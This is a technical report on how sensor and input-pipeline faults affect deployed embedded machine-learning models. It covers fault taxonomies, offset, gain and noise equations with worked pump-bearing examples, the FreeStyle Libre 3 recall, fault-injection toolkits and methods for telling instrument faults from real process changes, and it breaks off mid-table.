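# Sensor and Input Faults in Deployed Machine Learning: Detection, Adaptation and Safe Response in Embedded Systems

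## Sensors, input pipelines and the kinds of fault

A machine-learning model inside a car, an aircraft, a medical device or a battery-powered instrument depends on sensors. Its developers trained it on readings from working sensors, but sensors in use age, crack, get dirty and work loose, and the software that prepares their readings can corrupt good ones. The model usually still produces an output from faulty input. Engineers who work on sensor and input faults want to know how each kind of fault changes the data, how a system can detect it, when the system can keep operating despite it, and what the system should do when it cannot.

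On 24 November 2025 Abbott Diabetes Care told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because some of them gave glucose readings that were too low. People with diabetes wear these sensors on the skin, and the sensors send continuous readings to a phone or hand-held reader. By 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The agency put the recall in its most serious class.

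A falsely low glucose reading can make a harmful treatment decision seem sensible. Someone who sees a reading of 60 mg/dL, which is low, eats something sweet or delays the next dose of insulin. If the true level is 180, either choice pushes it higher. Abbott intends these devices to replace blood tests for treatment decisions, so a user may well have no second reading to compare. The FDA advises checking with a blood glucose meter whenever a reading does not match the symptoms.

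The readers and phone apps were not faulty, and Abbott (2025) traced the cause to one of several production lines. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that about 3 million US sensors were affected. At the time, it counted 736 severe events, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States. A report of an associated event does not prove that a low reading caused it.

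The recall concerned a sensor, not a machine-learning model, but a model that took its input from the same sensor would have been no better able than the patient to detect the error. Sixty is an ordinary glucose reading, so a program that forecasts glucose or suggests doses cannot detect from that number alone that the true level is three times as high.

### From the physical quantity to the model's input

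An accelerometer on a pump housing might feed a small model that sorts vibration into "normal" and "worn bearing". In this illustration, the housing's vibration peaks at 2 g, twice the acceleration of gravity. Inside the sensor, a small mass presses on a piezoelectric crystal, which produces an electric charge under stress. *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, by Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, lists the ways such sensors fail. The bond under the crystal can weaken, so that less of the stress reaches the crystal. The crystal can crack, or lose some or all of its sensitivity after a short time above its operating temperature. A lead wire can also lose contact.

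An amplifier then turns the charge into a voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter measures the voltage at fixed intervals and records it as a whole number. A 12-bit converter can record 4,096 different numbers. Over a range of −16 g to +16 g, these are 0.0078 g apart, and 2 g is recorded as 256. A sagging supply voltage or a range too narrow for the signal will make the number wrong at this stage.

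The system then processes the signal, usually with a filter that removes irrelevant frequencies, and adds a time stamp. To prepare the data for the model, the software cuts the stream into windows and converts the numbers back into units of g. It subtracts the mean of the training data (say 0 g), divides by their standard deviation (say 1 g), and stores the result as an 8-bit integer in steps of 1/32. The peak of 2 g therefore enters the network as 64.

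If one line of that software assumes a range of ±8 g, the same reading of 256 is treated as 1 g, and the network receives 32. Every vibration then appears at half its true size, although the sensor is working correctly. A crystal that had come half unstuck would produce input that looks just the same.

The input pipeline is this chain, from the vibrating metal to the integer. A camera's pipeline is longer. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of the sensors a vehicle uses to observe its surroundings, divides a camera into five parts: the lens, the body, the mosaic of colour filters over the pixels, the image sensor, and the image signal processor, which reconstructs a full-colour picture from the mosaic. The picture is then resized and scaled for the model. A LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, has emitters, detectors,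 a scanning mechanism and timing electronics, each of which can fail separately. A radar has antennas, a transceiver and a digital signal processor.

### Fault, error and failure

The car industry takes its standard terms from the vocabulary of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. As Possenti and colleagues restate them, the three basic terms form a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component or a whole system fail. An error is the difference between a value the system measures or computes and the correct value. A failure is the end of some intended behaviour as a result of the fault.

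On the pump, the weakened bond is the fault, and the reading of 1.4 g instead of 2 g is the error. A failure occurs when the monitor does not warn of a worn bearing. The error may never lead to a failure, since a badly worn bearing could shake hard enough to raise the alarm anyway. A fault may also cause no error, as when a lens is scratched at the edge and the software crops that edge away.

The chain also repeats from one level of a system to the next. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a glossary for automated driving, adds that a subsystem in an error state can be a fault for the system around it. An error in the sensor is therefore a fault for the model, and people who work at different levels can use the same word for different things without noticing. Balaban and colleagues, for example, define a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the sensor's output while the monitored system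 is in order, which is an error in ISO's terms.

Their condition that the monitored system be working properly matters more than the term they use. A rising temperature reading may come from a failing thermometer or from an overheating bearing, and the two call for different responses. Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024) regard telling these apart as the most significant challenge in the field in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*.

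### Limitations and attacks

A low sun can blind a camera even when nothing in it is broken. A workable test for a fault is whether a working sensor of the same type, in the same spot, would have reported something different. A working camera would have been just as blind, so glare exposes a limitation of the camera rather than a fault.

Such cases fall under a different standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). In this standard, a performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, and a triggering condition is the circumstance that exposes that limit. For glare, the insufficiency is the camera's limited brightness range and the trigger is the low sun. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, even though every part is working as built. ISO considers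 the standard particularly relevant to machine learning, and the standard covers hazards caused by poor robustness to variations in sensor input.

Faults and limitations need different remedies. A mechanic can fix a fault such as dead pixels by replacing the camera, and having a second, identical camera also helps. Neither helps much with glare, a limitation, because the sun will blind the other camera too. The remedy for a limitation is a better design, another type of sensor or a narrower operational design domain (ODD), meaning the stated conditions under which the system is designed to work.

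If someone deliberately shines a laser into the lens, the picture may again look much the same, but an attacker chooses the moment and can adapt to the defence. ISO leaves attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities to a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The categories overlap in places. ISO assigns the effects of weather and electromagnetic interference to both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, along with several more specialised standards. It also lists ISO 21448 as due for revision. Many perception researchers, including Possenti and colleagues, use "fault" loosely for anything that corrupts a sensor's output, even fog.

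### Faults written as equations

A fault leaves a characteristic pattern in the signal, whatever its cause. In the table, x(t) is the true value at time t, n(t) is ordinary sensor noise, and y(t) is the reading. A fault-free sensor gives y(t) = x(t) + n(t).

| Fault | Reading y(t) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | x(t) + b + n(t) | A resistance thermometer warms itself with its own measuring current and reads 0.5 °C high. |
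| Gain change | a·x(t) + n(t), with a ≠ 1 | An accelerometer with a weakened bond and a = 0.7 turns 2 g into 1.4 g. |
| Drift | x(t) + b(t) + n(t), with b(t) changing slowly | A thermometer in a furnace gains 2 °C a year and reads 3 °C high after 18 months. |
| Added noise | x(t) + n(t) + w(t), with w(t) random | Poor grounding adds noise of 4 Pa to a pressure sensor's usual 3 Pa, which makes 5 Pa in all. |
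| Stuck value | c | A humidity sensor reports 41% before, during and after a rainstorm. |
| Saturation | x(t) + n(t), cut off at a lower limit L and an upper limit U | An accelerometer with limits of ±16 g reports 16 g for a 40 g knock. |
| Spikes | x(t) + n(t) + p(t), with p(t) = 0 except at isolated moments | A room thermometer jumps from 20 °C to 900 °C for one sample. |
| Missing data | x(t) + n(t) when m(t) = 1, no value when m(t) = 0 | A wireless sensor loses every tenth packet. |
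| Delay | x(t − d) + n(t − d) | A camera frame arrives 0.8 s late in a car doing 20 m/s, which has moved 16 m in the meantime. |
| Misalignment | R·x(t) + s + n(t), with R a rotation and s a shift in space | A LiDAR turned by 1° places an object 50 m away almost 0.9 m to one side. |

The table's forms for offset, drift, gain change and a stuck value follow Balaban and colleagues, and its other forms extend their notation. Its form for noise differs from theirs, in which random noise replaces the signal altogether. Jombo and colleagues also describe a milder case, in which the variance of the output rises above its usual level. Other faults they list are crosstalk, where a sensor responds to a quantity it should ignore; hysteresis, where the reading for a given input depends on whether the input is rising or falling; and hard-over faults, where the output goes above its maximum.

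Saturation can be a limitation or a fault. A sound accelerometer clips a 40 g knock that exceeds its range, and a sound camera saturates in glare, so these are limitations. Saturation is a fault when an engineer has set the wrong range or when damage has lowered the sensor's upper limit.

The equations also show why some faults are much harder to notice than others. A stuck value or a jump to 900 °C stands out from the readings alone. With a constant offset, y(t) = x(t) + b + n(t) is what a fault-free sensor would report if the true value were higher by b, so that signal alone can't separate the two cases. Telling them apart takes a second measurement or some knowledge of what x(t) can plausibly be. Balaban and colleagues mention the term "tame" for faults whose readings stay close to the normal range and move with the true signal, and they suggest that offset and drift can be among them.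 The low readings from the glucose sensors were a fault of this kind.

The shape of a fault does not reveal its cause. Corrosion at the junction of a thermocouple, a thermometer made of two joined metals, can produce an offset, a gain change, an intermittent signal or no signal at all. The pipeline can also turn one fault into another. When a packet goes missing, the software may repeat the last value, so that the model receives a stuck value, or fill the gap with zero, which may look like a genuine measurement.

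### Permanent and intermittent faults

Any fault in the table can come and go. For an offset, the sensor reading is y(t) = x(t) + k(t)·b + n(t), where k(t) is 1 while the fault is active and 0 otherwise. Once a permanent fault begins, k(t) stays at 1 until someone repairs the sensor. The fault may begin abruptly, as when a wire breaks, or develop gradually. An intermittent fault goes away without repair and then returns. ISO 26262 also covers transient faults, which happen once and leave no lasting damage, such as a flipped bit in memory.

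Intermittent faults are the harder kind to deal with. A connector that loses contact only when the engine vibrates will pass every workshop test done without vibration. Kajmakovic, Diwold and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Detection in a Redundant Sensor Architecture*, point out that intermittent faults are hard to detect because they mostly occur at irregular intervals, and that they often precede a permanent fault. They are therefore worth recording even when each episode does no harm.

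Kajmakovic and colleagues name two common forms of sensor ageing, a change in calibration and a slower response. The slower response is easy to miss because a slow sensor produces much the same curve as a slow process.

### Five origins, and a toolkit for imitating them

The equations classify faults by their effect on the signal, while Possenti and colleagues classify them by root cause. Their taxonomy covers camera, LiDAR and radar together and has five categories: hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" (combinations of the others). They also provide an open-source toolkit of 94 routines for fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting good data to test how a system responds.

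| Origin | Examples | Camera routines | LiDAR routines | Radar routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels, a weakening laser diode | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Fog, mud on a lens, radar echoes off a wall | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | A sensor that vibration has shifted on its mount | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | Lost packets, late or truncated frames | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Combined | A cracked lens that lets in moisture | 3 | 3 | 3 |
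| Total | | 41 | 27 | 26 |

Radar has only three hardware routines because researchers have documented radar hardware faults less than the others. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262 and environmental faults under ISO 21448, while the combined category falls under both.

Sorting faults by cause helps whoever has to repair them, but no one can identify the cause from the data alone. A blurred image appears under three of the origins, because the camera's vibration reduction may have failed (hardware), moisture may have settled on the lens (environmental), or the focal length may have drifted (calibration). The software category is also too narrow. It covers the sensor's firmware and the manufacturer's software kit, but not the resizing, scaling and conversion that an application performs before it calls its model. A mistaken range setting in the application,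 like the one on the pump, therefore falls outside it.

The toolkit works on recordings from Boreas, a public driving dataset. A user chooses a fault, one of four severity levels from mild to extreme, and a burst, which is a run of consecutive frames during which the fault is active. Faults that develop slowly, such as an ageing laser, can increase in severity from one burst to the next. Damage that stays in place, such as a crack, keeps the same pattern throughout a burst, while passing disturbances change from frame to frame. The toolkit records the fault, the affected part, the severity and the random seed for every frame, so that another laboratory can reproduce the corruption exactly and a detector can be scored against the known faults.

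Some routines use a physical formula. The fog routine multiplies the strength of a LiDAR echo from distance r by exp(−2σr), where σ measures how strongly the fog weakens light. It also deletes every echo from beyond the visibility distance, V = 3.912/σ. In fog with 100 m visibility, an object 50 m away therefore returns 2% of its normal echo. Most of the other severity levels are rules of thumb in which a larger setting only means more damage.

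That is the main weakness, and Possenti and colleagues acknowledge it. They have not calibrated the severity levels against real degraded sensors, so "severe" dirt on a lens corresponds to no known amount of dirt. Their published examples show a single frame for each type of sensor, and for several of these they picked the most visible effect from 100 random patterns. They ran no perception model on the corrupted data, so the toolkit has no figures yet for how much any fault reduces accuracy. The camera routines alter the finished picture, so they cannot reproduce what an image signal processor would do with damaged raw data. The processor might hide a defect or spread it to neighbouring pixels.

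The combined faults deserve extra caution. Possenti and colleagues derived them by pairing single faults, and apart from these pairings the toolkit applies at most one fault to a frame. They argue that combinations behave in new ways and are missed by detectors built for single faults, which is plausible but still needs measurements to support it.

### What is different on a small device

An embedded model runs on a small processor inside the product, with little of the storage, spare computing power or engineering support that a model on a server has. These limits rule out many otherwise good ways of handling faults.

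The first thing a deployed device lacks is the correct answer for each prediction. During development every training example has a label, so developers can count the model's mistakes. On the pump, nobody opens the bearing after each prediction to check whether it was worn. The device therefore cannot measure its own accuracy and has to infer problems from the readings or the model's behaviour. Most devices get fewer labels than a glucose monitor, whose user can occasionally supply one with a blood meter.

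Data also arrive one sample at a time. Many statistical checks compare a batch of recent inputs with the training data, and a single sample has no spread to compare. The device can collect more samples first, but the fault continues to affect the inputs while it waits.

Memory limits how much data a device can collect. A microcontroller might have 256 kilobytes of working memory. One colour picture of 320 by 240 pixels, at one byte per colour channel, takes up 225 kilobytes, which leaves no room for a second frame to compare with the first. An accelerometer with three axes, 100 samples a second and two bytes per sample would fill the entire memory in a little over seven minutes. Drift takes months, so the device has to keep a summary instead, such as a running average, which needs only a few bytes per axis but discards all other information.

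An int8 model, a network whose weights and internal values are 8-bit integers, limits the range and resolution of its input. On the pump, each integer step is 1/32 g and the highest integer is 127, so the network's input stops just short of 4 g. A 10 g knock is entered as 127, the same as a 4 g knock, although the sensor measured both correctly. An offset of 0.01 g is about a third of a step, so it leaves roughly two readings in three at the same integer. A monitor that checks only the network's input will be slow to detect such an offset, and one that checks the converter's output has a better chance.

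Processing time also limits which checks a system can run. A camera that delivers ten frames a second leaves 100 milliseconds for each. If the model needs 80, every check on the input has to fit into the remaining 20 along with all the other work, and a check that waits for the next frame adds another 100 milliseconds. In a car or an aircraft, a correct warning that comes too late may be useless. Kajmakovic and colleagues, who designed their method for industrial automation, required it to be computationally light and to need no training, so they ruled out computationally heavy machine-learning approaches. The case for light computation is stronger on a device that runs on a battery.

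Finally, no engineer is monitoring the device. A team that runs a model on a server can notice something odd on a dashboard and roll back to an earlier version. A sensor node in a field or a patch on someone's arm has to detect faults itself, often without a network connection, and its user may not know what a normal reading looks like. According to Abbott, the company's internal testing established the fault in the glucose sensors.

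## How a fault changes the data the model receives

A sensor fault and a real change in the monitored system can both alter a model's input. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason et al., 2021) uses a notation that separates the two. L stands for the hidden state of whatever the sensor observes, and E stands for the conditions of observation. The function m_E turns L into the data the model receives under those conditions, X = m_E(L). For a camera, L is the shape, appearance and position of the objects in the scene. For the pump, L is the true vibration of the housing, and m_E is the input pipeline.

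A fault changes m but not L, and the resulting change in the data is a measurement shift. The partly detached crystal causes one, since the pump itself runs as before. Eastwood and colleagues use the term only for shifts after which a model regains its accuracy once it extracts the same features from the new data as from the old. A camera with a blacked-out lens does not meet that condition, but this report uses the term more broadly and includes it, because the change comes from the measuring system.

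Such a change can reduce a model's accuracy almost to chance. CAMELYON17 is a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, which hospitals stain and scan in different ways. A network trained to recognise tumours in one hospital's images classified 99.3% of that hospital's images correctly but averaged only 55.8% at four others, where guessing would give about 50%. The hospitals' patients may differ too, but m probably explains most of the drop, because accuracy rose to 84% when Eastwood and colleagues updated only the network's batch-normalization layers, which rescale each channel by a stored mean and variance. They replaced the stored values with ones from the new hospital and used no new labels.

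For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room. They took 202,000 photographs of them, with the lamps on or off and with different settings for sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The picture on the screen never changed, so any difference between two shots of it under the same lamps came from the camera. Some settings removed so much detail that the images were of no practical use to a model.

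### Changes that are not faults

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) classifies the ways deployment data can differ from training data. It also assumes that each image reflects a hidden state, the patient's true anatomy. The table below applies this classification to the pump, with L for the hidden state, X for the data and Y for the label, "sound" or "worn".

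| What changes | Their name for it | Example on the pump |
|---|---|---|
| How a given state L appears in the data X | Acquisition shift | The bond under the crystal weakens. |
| The mix of states L | Population shift | The owner runs the pump faster than before. |
| The frequency of each label Y | Prevalence shift | The pumps age, and half the bearings are worn instead of a tenth. |
| How a given label Y appears in the state L | Manifestation shift | A new type of bearing vibrates less when it is worn. |
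| Which label Y people give to the same data X | Annotation shift | Inspectors start to count light wear as "worn". |

Only acquisition shift is a measurement shift. In the other four cases the readings are correct, so recalibrating the sensor would not help if, for example, inspectors had changed their standard for what counts as worn. Which of the four can occur depends on where the labels come from. If a mechanic opened each bearing to label it, the label records the wear that caused the vibration, and the frequency of wear or its symptoms may change. If an expert assigned the labels by looking at the recordings, the mix of states or the expert's standard may change.

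### Offset, gain and noise in one example

Suppose a sensor measures how much warmer a pump's bearing runs than an unworn reference bearing. The difference averages 0 °C for unworn bearings and 4 °C for worn ones, with a standard deviation of 1 °C in each group, and half of all bearings are worn. The device reports a worn bearing when the reading exceeds 2 °C, which is two standard deviations from both averages. If the readings in each group follow a normal distribution, the device misclassifies 2.3% of each group, so its overall error rate is also 2.3%.

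An offset of +1 °C raises the averages to 1 and 5. The average for sound bearings is now one standard deviation below the threshold, so 15.9% of them cause a false alarm, while the device misses 0.1% of the worn ones. The overall error is 8.0%.

A gain of 0.5 that applies to the whole reading, including the noise, moves the averages to 0 and 2 and halves the standard deviation. False alarms almost disappear, but the average reading for worn bearings now equals the threshold, so the device misses half of those bearings and its error rate is 25%. Gains like this occur in practice. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites factors of 0.3 to 0.7 from the aerospace literature.

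Added noise leaves the averages at 0 and 4. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.73 °C has a variance of 3, so it raises the variance within each group from 1 to 4 and doubles the standard deviation. Each average is then one standard deviation from the threshold, and the error is 15.9%.

A single equation covers all three faults. Let the reading be y = a·x + b + w, where a is the gain, b the offset and w the added noise, which has mean zero and variance s² and is independent of everything else. If x has mean μ and variance σ², then y has mean a·μ + b and variance a²σ² + s². The covariance of y with a second sensor's reading z is a times what it was before, because neither a constant nor independent noise varies with z. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlation:

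corr(y, z) = a·σ·ρ / √(a²σ² + s²)

Here ρ is the correlation before the fault. With a positive gain and no added noise, the formula reduces to ρ, so an offset or a positive gain does not change the correlation. Added noise moves it towards zero. The next table applies these results to the readings from all bearings together and assumes a correlation of 0.90 with a second sensor. The readings have mean 2 and variance 5, of which 1 is the variance within each group and 4 comes from the distance between the groups.

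| Fault | Mean | Variance | Correlation | Error at threshold 2 | Error at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 0.90 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Offset of +1 | 3 | 5 | 0.90 | 8.0% | 2.3% (threshold 3) |
| Gain of 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 25.0% | 2.3% (threshold 1) |
| Added noise | 2 | 8 | 0.71 | 15.9% | 15.9% (threshold 2) |

The figures hold for a fault that affects one sensor and stays constant over the whole record. If an offset b begins halfway through, the variance also rises by b²/4, because the record then contains two levels. Noise from a shared source, such as a supply line that feeds both sensors, can raise the correlation instead of lowering it. Some faults affect several sensors at once. Windmann and colleagues mention a buoy on which a low battery voltage affected every thermistor, a type of electrical thermometer.

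A change in how often bearings are worn can produce part of the same pattern. If three in four bearings are worn instead of half, the mean rises from 2 to 3, as it does with the offset, but the sensor is sound and the old threshold still gives an error of 2.3%. An engineer who looks only at the mean might diagnose an offset and raise the threshold to 3. The device would then miss 15.9% of the worn bearings, which are now the majority, and the error would rise to 12%, which is higher than the offset would have caused.

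Checking the variance could have prevented the mistake, since it is 5 with the offset and 4 with the extra wear, but estimating a variance takes many readings. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) gives an idea of how many. Its method correctly identified a change in disease frequency 85% of the time from 500 images and 95% from 1,000. It identified changes in image acquisition 89% of the time on average, using 500 images or, for one dataset, 250 examinations. When both changes happened together, its accuracy with 1,000 images was 100% on one dataset but only 77% and 79% on two others. A device that gets a few readings an hour would take days or weeks to collect that much data.

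### Reversible and irreversible faults

Moving the threshold fully corrected for the offset and the gain because the original reading can be calculated from the faulty one, using x = y − b for a known offset and x = y/a for a known, nonzero gain. It did not help with the random noise because many combinations of signal and noise add up to the same y, so no formula can recover x.

Some faults raise the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could reach from the given input. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) proves that an invertible transformation of the input leaves the Bayes error unchanged, so a reversible fault does not raise it. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves that processing the input can never lower the Bayes error, which applies to faults and repairs alike. Software can therefore recover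 what was lost to a reversible fault, but when a fault has raised the Bayes error, no later processing of the same data can reduce it.

A collapse in accuracy does not show which kind of fault has occurred. Eastwood and colleagues corrupted pictures of handwritten characters in 47 classes. Their network scored 89.4% on the original pictures, but the most severe corruption reduced its score to 3.8%, hardly better than guessing. After they adapted the network with unlabelled corrupted pictures, it scored 84.6%, so the corrupted pictures still contained nearly all the information it needed.

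Saturation destroys information, but the model does not always need that information. If the bearing sensor cannot read above 3 °C, every higher reading becomes 3 °C, which is still above the threshold, and the error stays at 2.3%. If it cannot read above 1 °C, the alarm never sounds and the device misses every worn bearing. The best remaining rule is to treat a bearing as worn whenever the reading is at the limit, which gives an error of 8.0%. Missing data also raise the error, to about 7% if one reading in ten is lost and the device has to guess in those cases.

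Noise cannot be removed from a single reading, but the device can reduce it by averaging readings taken while the bearing's condition stays the same. Averaging 100 readings reduces independent noise from 1.73 °C to 0.17 °C and the error from 15.9% to 2.4%. It does not reduce an offset, which is the same in every reading.

Even an offset or a gain is reversible only within limits. The gain in the example halved the noise along with the signal. If all the spread of 1 °C came instead from electronics after the point where the signal weakens, the averages would move to 0 and 2 while the standard deviation stayed at 1, and the best threshold would give an error rate of 15.9%. Rounding also limits recovery. The pump's converter records a vibration of 2 g as 256, but if a crystal lost 99% of its sensitivity, the same vibration would come out as 2 or 3. Multiplying by 100 would restore the approximate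 size of the reading but not the lost detail. An offset also can't be fully reversed if it pushes the signal beyond the sensor's range, because the readings saturate.

Cameras have the same problem on a larger scale, since software cannot recover detail missing from the image sensor's electrical signal. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes m instead of repairing X. The system photographs a scene with several settings and keeps the picture for which the model's confidence is highest. In tests on 192,000 new photographs and the earlier collection, this raised accuracy by up to 47.58% over other approaches. It helps with a badly chosen exposure but cannot restore a dead sensor.

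### A frozen reading inside the normal range

A sensor stuck at one value carries no information about the present, so the model's output is no better than a guess. The fault may still be difficult to notice, because a model that processes one reading at a time receives an ordinary number. Checking the variance over the last minute would reveal the fault, since the variance would be zero, but a device that keeps only long-run averages can miss it, particularly if the sensor repeatedly freezes and recovers.

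A sensor that freezes intermittently can make a signal appear to vary more slowly without changing its mean or variance. Suppose the true values are 1, 3, 1, 3, 3, 1, 3, 1. If the sensor freezes on the first value for four samples and on the fifth for the next four, the device records 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3. Both series have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, but the value changes at six of the seven steps in the true series and at only one in the recorded series. A model meant to detect rapid vibration would receive a slowly changing signal instead. The values in this example were chosen so that the mean and variance match exactly. Over a long record they match approximately, as long as the sensor freezes at moments unrelated to the signal, because each frozen value is then a fair sample of the true ones.

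The obvious check for a stuck sensor is to look for repeated values. The method in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) treats six identical readings in a row as a stuck sensor, and it detected 99.6% of such faults in simulated data with fine resolution. Working sensors with coarse rounding also produce repeated values, so the method turns this check off for them. On recordings from eight real sensors, two of them coarsely rounded, detection of injected stuck values fell to 62.5%. Int8 inputs can cause the same problem because their steps are large.

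Detecting a fault is also easier than identifying it. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) describes a diagnostic system trained on five types of fault, none of which was a frozen reading. When the researchers froze sensor readings one standard deviation above or below their usual value, the system raised an alarm in all 3,150 test cases. In 2,840 of them (90.2%), it then misidentified the fault as one of the five it was trained on, which would have led a mechanic who trusted the label to look for the wrong defect.

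### One sensor, two explanations

A thermometer in a water tank shows 3 °C more than it did yesterday. Either the water is warmer or the thermometer has acquired a constant offset, and both would produce the same readings. Klymenko proves that no test on this thermometer's data can separate the two explanations better than chance, so more data from it or a larger neural network will not help. The same argument applies to a slow drift in the sensor and an equally slow trend in the water temperature. This is the identification problem, and solving it requires knowledge from outside the signal.

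Physical limits can help distinguish a sensor fault from a real change. If a heater can warm a tank by at most 0.1 °C a minute, a real rise of 3 °C takes at least half an hour, so a jump of 3 °C within one minute must come from the sensor. A gradual rise over an hour could have either cause. Klymenko tested this rule on two simulated processes, a tank that fills and a vessel that heats up. For sudden offsets of twice the noise level, the method attributed only 24% and 12% of the detected cases to the sensor. For offsets of five times the noise level or more, it attributed at least 97% to the sensor. Without the limit on the rate of change, it never identified an offset.

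The limit has to be right, though. When he injected process changes into the real recordings, the method wrongly attributed 24 of the 112 sudden changes it detected to the instrument, because the background signal sometimes moved faster than his limit.

A slow drift stays within any such limit, so a second source is needed. With a single sensor, Klymenko's method attributed only 2 of 207 detected drifts to the instrument and classified 176 as real changes in the process. He then added a sensor that measures how fast the quantity changes, as a flow meter does for the level in a tank. Adding up the flow gives an independent estimate of the level, and a drifting level sensor gradually departs from that estimate. With this second sensor, the method attributed 198 of 213 drifts correctly. This is close to a best case because the simulated rate sensor had a twentieth of the main sensor's noise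 and never failed.

The second sensor can measure a different quantity. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, use the fact that only a real change in a quantity affects the other quantities that depend on it. If the water in a closed tank really is 3 °C warmer, the pressure rises too. If the thermometer shows the increase but the pressure gauge shows no change, a faulty thermometer alone explains both readings, whereas a real temperature rise would require something else to have kept the pressure down at the same time. Their method favours the explanation with fewer simultaneous causes.

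They tested the method on records of New York taxi trips. One trip had a recorded distance of 9.4 miles, although it lasted 12 seconds, cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began. To cover that distance, the taxi would have had to travel at more than three times the speed of sound. The method correctly identified the distance as wrong. It also correctly classified two unexpectedly high fares of $52 as real; $52 was the flat rate for trips to or from JFK airport.

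The approach requires knowing which quantities influence which others, and it fails at the end of each causal chain. Suhr and colleagues show that if nothing the temperature affects is measured, a misreading cannot be distinguished from a real change, even with infinite data. Their model also assumes that the recorded value does not influence the process, an assumption that is false in any system with automatic control.

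A control loop can hide the signs of a sensor fault or move them elsewhere. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 21 °C and its thermometer begins to read 3 °C too high. The controller turns the heating down until the thermometer shows 21 °C again, when the room is actually at 18 °C. The temperature record looks normal, and the fault appears only as lower heating power and occupants who feel cold. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites research by Chahine and Noura on heating and ventilation systems as an illustration of this effect. A monitor for such a system has to use the controller's output as well as the sensor readings.

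### Do more features and larger models help?

Condition-monitoring systems often reduce each signal to a few features, such as its mean and variance, before a model uses it. By the equations above, an offset changes the mean but not the variance, while noise raises the variance and, over a long enough record, leaves the mean unchanged. Adams, DeCollo and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, a paper for the 2025 conference of the Prognostics and Health Management (PHM) Society.

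The study used a public dataset of 2,205 observations from a hydraulic system with 17 sensors, including six for pressure and four for temperature. Two types of model classified the condition of the cooler, the valve, the pump and the accumulator, a vessel that stores fluid under pressure. One was a classification tree, which applies a series of threshold tests, and the other was a random forest, which combines 100 such trees. With sound data and both features, the forest classified the accumulator's condition correctly in 98.2% of cases and the tree in 93.0%.

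Adams and colleagues then added noise or an offset to one sensor after another. Average accuracy hardly changed with one faulty sensor, but with several, the results matched the equations. Offsets quickly reduced the accuracy of models that used means and had no effect on models that used variances. Noise reduced the accuracy of the variance models almost at once, but when the researchers started with the least important sensors, the mean models stayed accurate until more than ten were noisy. Models that used both features lost accuracy more slowly than those that used only the vulnerable one, and forests generally lost accuracy more slowly than trees. Adams and colleagues therefore suggest larger feature sets and more complex models wherever sensor faults are likely.

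However, the faults were only in the training data, and the test data stayed clean. The experiment therefore represents a model trained with bad sensors and deployed with good ones, the opposite of a sensor that fails in use. For an offset, it makes little difference whether the fault occurs during training or after it. A model trained on bearing readings that are 1 °C too high puts its threshold at 3, and its error on correct readings is 8.0%, the same as when the offset appears after training. For noise, the difference is large. A model trained on noisy bearing readings still puts its threshold at 2, and its error on clean readings is only 2.3%, compared with 15.9% when the noise appears after training. A model can also learn to rely on other sensors if the noise is present during training, but not once it is deployed.

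Averaging over all 17 sensors further weakens the reassuring result for single faults. If a fault in one vital sensor caused a loss of 17 percentage points and faults in the others caused none, the average would show a loss of one point. The hydraulic system also tolerates sensor faults unusually well. An earlier study of it, *Detecting and Compensating Sensor Faults in a Hydraulic Condition Monitoring System* (Helwig, Pignanelli and Schütze, 2015), could compensate for the failure of as many as five sensors because the signals were so closely correlated, a redundancy that a patch with one accelerometer lacks.

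The advice about features should carry over to other systems, because it rests on arithmetic. However, a model that ignores the mean loses any information the mean carries about the machine. On the accumulator, for example, the tree scored 80.9% with variances alone. An offset doesn't change a signal's variance, but a gain of a multiplies it by a².

The advice about complexity is weaker. Trees and forests are closely related, and the comparison may show the benefit of averaging many models more than that of complexity. Windmann and colleagues compared a wider range of forecasting models and injected the faults where they occur in practice, into the inputs of models already trained on ordinary data. For each model they divided the squared error under its worst type of fault by the error without faults. On readings from an electricity transformer, with all seven channels to forecast, the results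 were:

| Model | Error without faults | Error under the worst fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, a recurrent network | 0.664 | 0.707 | 1.06 |
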